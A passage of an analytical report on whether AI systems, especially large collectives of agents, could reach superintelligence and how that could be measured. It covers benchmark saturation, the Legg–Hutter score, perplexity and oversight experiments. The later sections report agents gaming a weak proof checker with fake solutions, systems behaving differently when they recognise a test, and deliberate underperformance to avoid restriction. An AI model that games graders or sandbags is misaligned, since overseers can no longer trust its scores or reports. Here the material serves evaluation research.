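Chollet argued against the idea of a single machine that rapidly makes itself smarter. His argument is less of a problem for a collective, and in one way supports it. If civilisation is what makes people capable, then millions of AI systems that share tools, records and specialised work might become more capable in the same way. They also start with much of what human civilisation has written down. They would still need access to laboratories, customers and other sources of new knowledge.

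Chollet also appealed to a mathematical result that no method can be better than all others at every possible problem. Genewein and colleagues accept a similar limit. Their theoretical ideal of intelligence has the highest average score over all computable tasks, weighted toward simple ones, but not the highest score on every task. But a superintelligence only needs to beat people on nearly all the tasks that people care about, and those are a tiny fraction of the mathematically possible problems.

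His other main argument was that science already improves itself, since its discoveries provide better research tools, yet it progresses at a roughly steady pace while using exponentially more people and money. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that a company with AI systems capable of doing research could run 20 times as many copies within hours by moving computers from other work. Of the obstacles in this section, this is the only one that more copies might largely remove, at least for a while. It would return as research got harder, and the extra AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

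In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people had thousands of years ago, but better technology has made them far more powerful. AI adds to that technology, so they think AI should be compared with people who use it, not with people without it. They also expect AI's effects to take decades, because organisations, laws and working habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

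Most of this concerns what superintelligence would do to the world, not whether anyone could build it. A system could design better treatments than any group of experts, but regulators and hospitals could still take years to approve and adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI systems with people who use AI, which resembles the human-obsolescence definition, so a system could fail that test and still outperform the expert collective.

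Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some outcomes depend on so many small accidents that skilled forecasters may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted. If the best possible forecaster would be right 75 per cent of the time and a good team is right 73 per cent of the time, AI could improve on the team by only two percentage points. A few tasks like this would not rule out superintelligence, because the definition requires a system to outperform people on virtually all tasks, not every one. But if people were already near the limit in a large share of political and business planning, no amount of intelligence would meet the definition.

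## Why no existing test measures general superhuman ability

Anyone who built a system that outperformed the expert collective would have great difficulty proving it. Developers usually score AI systems on questions that people wrote, or have people judge the answers, and both methods become unreliable once a system knows more than those people do. Nobody has a practical way to measure general ability that gives results quickly and still works above the human level, which Genewein and colleagues call the *evaluation problem*. The problem could also delay superintelligence, because developers improve a system by changing it and checking whether its score goes up.

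### Benchmarks that models outgrow

A benchmark can distinguish between two models only while at least one of them still gets a fair number of questions wrong. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that appeared in 2020. GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 43.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 per cent without cheating.

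Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain this pattern with an S-shaped curve. A standard equation for such a curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. With *a* = 1, a model five units above the difficulty scores 99.3 per cent, and one eight units above it scores 99.97 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, the first gets about seven wrong and the second usually gets none wrong, so a handful of badly written questions would hide the difference between them.

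Humanity's Last Exam has gone through most of this cycle in under two years. Its makers developed it because the best models were scoring near the top of older tests, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in a January 2025 paper, which reported a best score of 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. On the curve above, a second advance in capability of the same size would raise the score to about 99 per cent, and a third would add only one more point.

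Even full marks on the exam would not demonstrate superintelligence, because people wrote the questions and know the answers. A group of experts that included those people would also get full marks. The exam's makers warned against treating a high score on expert-level questions as evidence of broader autonomous ability.

Models outgrow new, harder tests faster and faster. Genewein and colleagues cite *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) on this point. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that AI progress uses up benchmarks while the human judgement needed to replace them is scarce, and that hiring more question-writers does not solve the problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has run into the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities that matter for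 AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Researchers can also combine existing tests. Ho and colleagues used about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty to estimate one capability number for each of about 200 models. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. But if a model gets full marks on every benchmark, the method can give only a minimum for its capability. The scale also doesn't show where the expert collective would fall.

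The 2026 paper *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* instead estimates a model's ability from transcripts of its work. It interprets a new model's transcripts using those of reference models whose capability researchers already know. The idea is sensible, since two students can both get full marks even if one took an hour and the other ten minutes. But if the new model is far more capable than all the reference models, the estimate becomes guesswork.

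### Where human judgement runs out

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one, and a patient can tell whether a treatment has stopped their pain. Judging an answer is much harder when the reasons for it are as difficult to follow as the answer was to find.

First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics, gave an early example of experts disagreeing about an AI system's work. Lee, Bingham and colleagues (2026) report that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, solved six of the problems according to a majority of the experts who assessed its work, but that the experts disagreed about one of the six. Few professions have standards as strict as those for mathematical proof, so people who grade business plans or economic policies will probably disagree more often.

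When graders disagree, the examiners know that something is wrong. A mistake that all the graders share is more dangerous because no disagreement reveals it. If the graders agree on the wrong answer to 10 per cent of the questions, a system that always gives the true answer scores 90 per cent, while a system that has learned what the graders believe scores 100 per cent. Developers who train for the higher score will make their system less accurate.

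Graders also have limited time. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Lean made that reading unnecessary, but no such checker exists for a 10,000-page plan for a country's electricity grid, and an AI system might produce several such plans a day. Genewein and colleagues expect that above the human level, people will be unable to evaluate results themselves, or at least unable to do it fast enough to be useful.

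### From many fields to virtually all of them

Developers might reply that a system doesn't need to pass a single test of general ability if it beats experts in field after field. The strength of that argument depends on who picks the tasks. If examiners drew 100 tasks at random from all the mental tasks people do, and the system beat the experts at every one, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would win at least 97 per cent of such tasks. A system that won less often would have under a 5 per cent chance of winning all 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048.

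Nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks from which to draw a test sample. Researchers mostly test what they can score easily, which favours mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. Outperforming people on a hundred such tasks is weak evidence that a system would also outperform them at settling a dispute between two ministries or deciding which line of research to abandon. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not make the sample more representative.

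A narrow test can indicate a person's broad ability because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also plan a journey and notice when a client is upset. An AI system's abilities may not go together in this way. Claude Fable 5 helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture and then made almost no progress on Epoch AI's research test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single capability number is an oversimplification for this kind of reason.

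### A definition that nobody can compute

An ideal test of general ability would cover every possible task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later worked on *From AGI to ASI*, published a definition along these lines in 2007. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, understood as a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
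- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a task together with the world it takes place in. It is computable if a program could work out what the agent observes and what reward it receives after each action.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
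- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, the weighted total over all the environments.

A toy version has three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.25. A generalist that gets 80 per cent of the reward in all three scores 0.8 × 13/32, or 0.325.

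The full sum covers every task a computer could simulate, including tasks that require cooperation and tasks nobody has thought of yet. An agent can't get a high score by preparing for a particular list of questions, so the formula, unlike an ordinary benchmark, defines general intelligence.

Nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that goes through environments one by one and outputs the first whose shortest program is longer than a trillion bits. But the second program would itself be far shorter than a trillion bits, yet it would produce an environment that no program that short can produce. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

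Researchers could try to estimate the score from a sample of environments, but they would have to choose the weights. K depends on the programming language used for the programs. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, but a change of 20 bits makes an environment count about a million times more or less. Two examiners using different languages could therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

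Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score to explain what they mean by general intelligence, not to measure it. They consider limiting it to tasks of "current and future human interest", but somebody would have to draw up the list. They also note that the theory is about how well an agent learns over its lifetime, so it applies more naturally to a model's design and training method than to a finished model. Nobody knows the expert collective's score either, so there would be nothing to compare a system's score with.

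### The price of a direct trial

In principle, somebody could test for superintelligence under the strict definition by giving an AI system and a large group of experts the same problem and seeing which does better. But at the $200,000 a year per expert assumed earlier, even a group a third as large, 10,000 experts, would cost $20 billion over ten years (100,000 person-years).

Testing one task would cost $20 billion, so testing 100 would cost $2 trillion and take a million experts away from their other work. Running each task only once would also leave doubt about whether the system wins reliably, because one group of experts may be lucky and another badly led. The results would take ten years, and the developers would have replaced the tested system long before then.

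Money can't solve some of the difficulties. The definition limits the experts to the technology and knowledge of 2010, but biologists can't forget what they have since learned about proteins from AlphaFold. Somebody also has to decide which answer is better. That would be easy for a working fusion reactor, but judging a theory of how economies grow would raise the problems human graders usually face.

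### Contests and tests written by AI

A much cheaper option is to let AI systems compete with each other at games or other contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. These contests get harder as the opponents improve. Under chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points. But a rating only compares a player with the others being rated, and if they all share a weakness, their games may never expose it. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that another program had found by searching for weaknesses. Contests also suit only some kinds of work. For example, two AI systems can debate a new medicine, but the debate has a winner only if someone can judge it.

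AI systems could also write the tests. One system would set problems for another and make them harder whenever the other succeeded. This works well if a problem is much easier to make than to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and check a proposed answer almost instantly, but recovering the primes from their product is far harder.

For most questions, either the setter knows the answer, in which case the test can't go far beyond the setter's own ability, or another model has to judge the solver's answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks a model judge below a check that a computer can simply run, because other systems can learn to fool the judge. Researchers have tried having one system attack the judge while another repairs it, and combining the verdicts of many imperfect judges. Both methods help, but neither guarantees a correct verdict,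 and models with similar training may all accept the same wrong answer.

SuperARC, which extends an existing set of abstract puzzles, also needs no human question-writers. A program generates its tasks at different levels of Kolmogorov complexity, so there is always a harder level. Each task has one known way to generate it, though not necessarily the shortest. Genewein and colleagues think tests of this kind might resist saturation far into the superhuman range. These tests measure how well a system finds hidden patterns and uses them to make predictions. A superintelligence should be very good at that, but a system that could not run a clinical trial might be very good at it too.

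### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's leaders favour a measure based on compression. A computer can compress a text by giving short codes to whatever it expects and longer codes to surprises, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI systems get most of their intelligence from training as predictors, or equivalently compressors, on a very large body of data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is usual to give its logarithm,

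log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a 50 per cent chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results with the proposal on 22 November 2026. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), they cover 13 models, all scored on the same internal OpenAI code. Pachocki puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively.

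Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made perplexity part of a proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

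One advantage of perplexity is that models can't reach a perfect score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Nobody knows exactly how low perplexity can go. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says that perplexity has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

The comparison with IQ is misleading, though. An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people, whereas perplexity isn't measured relative to human ability. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next token, although those models were far worse at almost everything else. So perplexity can't measure how far a system exceeds human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

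Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss, the same measure under another name, an excellent research tool. But it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method of combining benchmarks:

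| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses but differ by up to 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

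Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, but only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's because each company uses its own test data and units. Companies also divide text into tokens differently (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If the logarithms for a passage add up to 1,000, the log-perplexity is 1.0 for a company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.8 for one that splits it into 1,250. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

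Kaplan would rather combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these would assess a finished model much better. But the capability score relies on benchmarks, so developers would have to keep finding harder ones.

Perplexity is the wrong measure of collective superintelligence because it describes the underlying model, so it is the same whether one copy is running or 10,000. Pachocki says that reasoning step by step does not lower it, and neither would working in a team. Even if the Navier–Stokes agents were far more capable as a team than any one of them alone, their perplexity would be the same.

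### Unsolved problems and economic output

People can't write an answer key for a problem that nobody has solved, so solving one is much better evidence of superhuman ability than a high exam score. Genewein and colleagues suggest going further and using open-ended goals, such as scientific progress in general, that only a broadly intelligent system could reach. They acknowledge that successes are rare, so such a test would be slow and its results noisy.

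The results also depend heavily on which problems people choose. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) lists what AI systems had achieved in mathematics by September 2026. Two systems, Aristotle and Aletheia, had resolved 13 of some 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, just under 2 per cent. Another, AlphaEvolve, had made progress on 23 of 67 problems, or 34 per cent. The higher percentage does not make AlphaEvolve the better system, because the lists were different and making progress on a problem is easier than solving it.

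Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it. It may remain unsolved because generations of experts have failed, or because few people have tried. Each problem can also be used as a test only once, since the next system may have read the solution. Most problems with indisputable solutions are in mathematics, so a system could solve many of them without being tested on any other human activity.

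Economic output covers far more kinds of work, but it measures what customers pay, which can fall as systems improve. If a translation costs $1,000 from a person and $1 from an AI system, and customers order 100 times as many, spending on translation still falls by 90 per cent. Genewein and colleagues expect much of the mental work that AI can do to become a cheap commodity in this way.

Economic output depends on the amount of work as well as its quality. A billion AI clerks might double the size of the world economy by handling routine paperwork, yet be unable to design a better battery than a large group of chemists could. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take great ability but add almost nothing to output. Even where output does reflect ability, part of the credit belongs to the people who chose the work and directed the systems, and economic statistics don't separate their contribution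 from that of the systems.

### Scores that come from a flawed grader

All these tests assume that a system earns its score in the way the examiners intended. That assumption failed in the simulated mathematics conference described earlier, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind ran. The 100 agents were given 71 conjectures to prove and told not to cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Once one agent had found the flaw, fake solutions spread to every problem still open within 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected, but someone looking only at the scoreboard would have thought the group had solved everything.

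According to tbreak, the proof checker was lightweight. Examiners can guard against such flaws by running several independent checkers, but this is harder outside mathematics, where they may not have even one good checker.

Wrong answers that a grader accepts as right are a bigger problem on harder tests, because the grader has to be more accurate when right answers are rare. A test for superintelligence would have to be extremely hard, so its grader would have to be extremely accurate.

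Large groups of agents are also more likely to find a flaw in a test, since only one agent has to find it and can then tell the others. By exploiting it, a team could score far above a single agent without being any better at the task.

Genewein and colleagues explain that people design automated graders for the behaviour they expect. If agents with a great deal of computing power can't reach a goal in the expected way, they may find another way that the grader wasn't built to detect. The researchers suggest using other AI systems as referees, which would have to resist persuasion by the agents they monitor and avoid colluding with them.

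### Systems that recognise a test

A system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects this awareness to increase further in more capable models and today's main methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable.

The resulting error can make a score too high or too low. A system that has learned to please graders may take more care in a test than it would with a customer's work. A system may also do badly on purpose, for instance if a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. Examiners then can't tell whether a low score means the system couldn't do the task or was holding back.

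This problem affects tests of decisions much more than tests of proofs, because a correct proof is correct whether or not the system knew it was being tested. If a system acts recklessly in 5 per cent of real situations but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, examiners will see reckless behaviour in only 0.5 per cent of their tests, a tenth of the true rate. They could make the tests more realistic, but they can't safely put a real hospital or power grid at risk to find out what a system would do with it. More capable systems are also likely to be better at recognising simulations.

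## What weaker systems can and cannot tell us in advance

The argument that many human-level systems could add up to a superintelligence is untested because nobody has human-level systems to combine, but it is testable, since researchers can already look for evidence for or against it in groups of weaker systems. If coordination is as powerful as the argument requires, large teams of today's agents should probably do better than one agent given the same amount of computation. Supporters could reply that teamwork only starts to help once the members reach human level. That may be true, but the more they rely on this reply, the less any experiment on weaker systems could prove them wrong.

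Several observations would be informative before any superintelligence exists:

| What to observe | Supports the argument if | Counts against it if |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, each compared with one agent using the same compute | The team's lead keeps growing | The lead levels off or shrinks |
| The same comparison on work that no checker can score, such as long-range planning | Teams still win | Teams win only where a good checker exists |
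| Teams built from more and more capable models | The lead survives as the members improve | Better models gain less from teamwork |
| Mistakes that copies of one model have in common | Different instructions or experience make them rarer | They stay as common whatever the copies read |
| Teams compared with larger and larger groups of human experts | The team's margin holds | A few dozen experts are enough to erase it |

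How far an observation should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the argument is true than if it is false. Suppose somebody gives the argument a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2, and thinks a lead still growing at 1,000 agents has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the argument is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing such a lead multiplies the odds by four, to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Seeing the lead level off divides them by four, to 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. Even an impressive result leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely either way.

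### Fitting a curve to early results

To extrapolate a trend, researchers choose a type of curve, adjust it to fit their measurements and read off later values. A common choice in AI is the power law,

*y* = *a* × *x*^*b*.

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log *y* = log *a* + *b* log *x*. The researchers then choose the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the line and the measurements.

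The search for hidden contradictions in the ScaleMAS experiments shows how extrapolating from smaller systems can overestimate what larger ones will do. One agent found 4.1 per cent of the contradictions and 16 agents found 29.4 per cent. A power law through those two results has an exponent of 0.71 and predicts that 128 agents would find 129 per cent, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve that can't exceed 100 per cent predicts about 70 per cent. The 128 agents actually found 50.9 per cent.

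More data would help, but often not until late. Suppose some ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. It might go on doubling, or it might follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000, with the value

1,000 × 2^*t* / (2^*t* + 999)

after *t* years.

| Year | Continued doubling | Plateau at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
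| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

If each measurement can be off by 10 per cent, nobody can tell the curves apart for the first six years. By year 14, the curve that keeps growing is 17 times as high as the one that levels off. Early data can't show the height of the plateau either, because raising it to 10,000 would increase the year 6 value only from 60 to 64.

Genewein and colleagues describe AI progress in similar terms. AI speeds up research while research problems get harder, and the long-run result depends on the difference between those two rates, which is hard to measure near the start. If AI systems improve their successors, growth could be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises over time. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Real systems run into limits long before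 that, which bends the curve into an S. AI has only just begun to automate AI research, so nobody knows where the curve would bend.

Forecasts of computing power are more reliable than forecasts of what it will achieve. If every new ability needs exponentially more compute, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over limited ranges but have failed in some cases. They recommend using several models at once and revising them often.

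Jakub Pachocki's post about perplexity contains two extrapolations, the first much better supported than the second. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists his figures. The first extrapolation extends a curve of prediction loss, which OpenAI has measured for many models. In the second, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. This assumes that the next drop will matter as much as the last one, which brought groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Even a well-fitting curve for single models doesn't show how much those models would gain from working in a group of 10,000.

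### Forecasts are opinions

Some recent forecasts have very short timelines. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in training could conceivably come in the same year. His reason, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is that AI-driven research could trigger rapid breakthroughs.

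Forecasters know a great deal about current systems, and their opinions deserve some weight, but their forecasts are not test results. They have also seen much the same evidence, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters. In 1965, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

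The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the evidence does. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is a collection of tasks and the two events should be close together. The difference in wording moved the date by 69 years, whereas the date for outperforming people at every task had moved by only 13 years since the previous year's survey, which put it at 2060.

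### Weaker supervisors and stronger systems

Researchers can also study an existing system as a stand-in for a similar one that doesn't exist yet. In the best-known experiments of this kind, they investigate how people could train an AI system that knows more than they do.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of work in 2023. A small model at the level of GPT-2 stood in for the people, and GPT-4 stood in for the superhuman system. The small model labelled a set of examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. They then tested GPT-4 against the correct answers and calculated how much of the gap between the two models it had closed:

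recovered share = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

Here *W* is the weak supervisor's score, *S* is the strong model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If these are 60, 75 and 90 per cent, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between *W* and *C*.

GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor. With the best method, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the strong model outperforms its supervisor by more if training encourages it to rely on its own predictions, or if the supervision passes through a series of models. The results were far worse on predicting which of two replies people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. GPT-4 recovered only about a tenth of the gap on that task.

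Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their stand-in differs from the real case. A future system will have read an enormous amount of human writing, so it might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also probably learned much of what it needed from text in which people had already done similar tasks, but no such text exists for superhuman tasks. The formula also has a practical problem, because calculating *C* requires correct answers, which nobody would have for a system that knows more than everyone else.

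Later studies have tried different kinds of supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) withholds the weak model's labels when they are likely to do harm, and says existing methods are still far from recovering a strong model's full ability. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's work instead of labelling or judging it. The criticism improved answers even when the strong model's parameters stayed fixed, and training on the criticism improved the model itself.

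*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't the heart. Such exclusions are enough to estimate a system's accuracy. Suppose the system must assign each case to one of five fields, and an expert rules out one of the four wrong fields, chosen at random. Only wrong answers can match the excluded field, and they do so a quarter of the time. If the system's answers match it in 5 per cent of cases, the system is wrong in about 20 per cent. The method could help compare a group of agents with a group of specialists, but it fails if the right answer lies in a field that no person understands.

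The evidence is less encouraging when conditions change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studied cases in which the training examples differ from those the model is later given. With the basic method, the strong model often performed worse than its weak supervisor. People should expect such a change in conditions when they move from today's systems to superintelligent ones.

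Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT estimated in 2025 how much harder supervision gets as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side supervises the other, and fitted curves to the results. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if it could pass up a chain of increasingly strong models. When the strongest model was 400 Elo points above the first supervisor, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in a debate, 13.5 per cent in a game of hidden identities, 10.0 per cent when the supervisor had to find malicious code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fell further as the gap widened. These figures come from fitted curves, so they have the usual weaknesses of extrapolation.

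People have weaknesses as supervisors that a small model doesn't reproduce. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested human evaluators and found that looking things up online made them more confident in an AI system's answers, even when the answers were wrong. It also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and concluded that its evaluators had probably done well because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage disappears as models improve, so success with one generation may not carry over to the next.

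All these experiments test whether people could control a superintelligence, not whether a collective could become one. The same design could test the second question, with a team of older models standing in for the human-level systems and a newer model for the superintelligence. The BrowseComp scores mentioned earlier allow a rough version of this test. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents closed about two thirds of the gap between a single Opus 4.6 agent and a single agent running the later Claude Mythos 5. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one benchmark on which every score is high, and the team probably used far more computing than a single agent. A proper experiment would use many tasks, including some that the older model almost always fails.

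### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis made his question about Einstein more specific at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him calling this a test of AGI. A system that passed would have matched one exceptional person, which would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier. It would not show that the system could outperform the expert collective, which includes people like Einstein.

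The test requires training a new model on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that the quicker approach, asking a modern model to pretend it is 1911, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and called it Machina Mirabilis. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which comes close to the idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a closed lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. Even with that help, the model mostly failed. It usually imitated the style of old physics books without working out how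 the phenomena were related.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They knew of no larger model of this kind. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines or the helicopter. They also showed models trained on old text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, and larger models did slightly better, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

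Old text is hard to keep free of later knowledge. When asked about the American president of 1936, the model talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed, because the researchers' filters had missed some newer documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a model called TypewriterLM, checks for leaks more systematically. It tests recall of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and counts correct answers about events after the training cutoff as signs of a leak. The check works only if a model can recall events from before the cutoff, because a model with poor recall would seem clean even if its training text contained many leaks.

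If a model trained only on old text came up with general relativity, researchers would first have to rule out that later text had leaked into its training data. A failure by a model as small as today's historical models would be almost worthless as evidence. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which came out in 2022 and was far from able to produce the mathematics of 2026.

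Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects larger models to fail too. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into deduction, which applies a rule to a case; induction, which infers a rule from many cases; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents the abductive leap from experience to new axioms. Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity from data, so in Zahavy's view he needed abduction. The history is persuasive about Einstein, but it can't establish what language models, which work differently, are unable to do.

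Experiments outside history have given mixed results. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues showed a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. Yet Mullainathan called an AI's May 2026 disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures a true conceptual advance, because the AI had introduced small new abstractions. He added that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature.

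Simulated worlds with invented laws avoid the problem of leaks. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built a simple AI scientist called Albert that uses instruments to explore virtual environments whose laws of nature are completely different from ours. No book describes those laws, so researchers can use the most capable modern models instead of small ones trained on old newspapers. They could also compare one copy with 1,000 copies as often as they liked. If the 1,000 copies found laws that one copy with the same amount of computing never found, that would be direct evidence for the collective argument. But people or their software must program the laws, so the test covers only worlds they can already describe.

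### Whether lessons carry over

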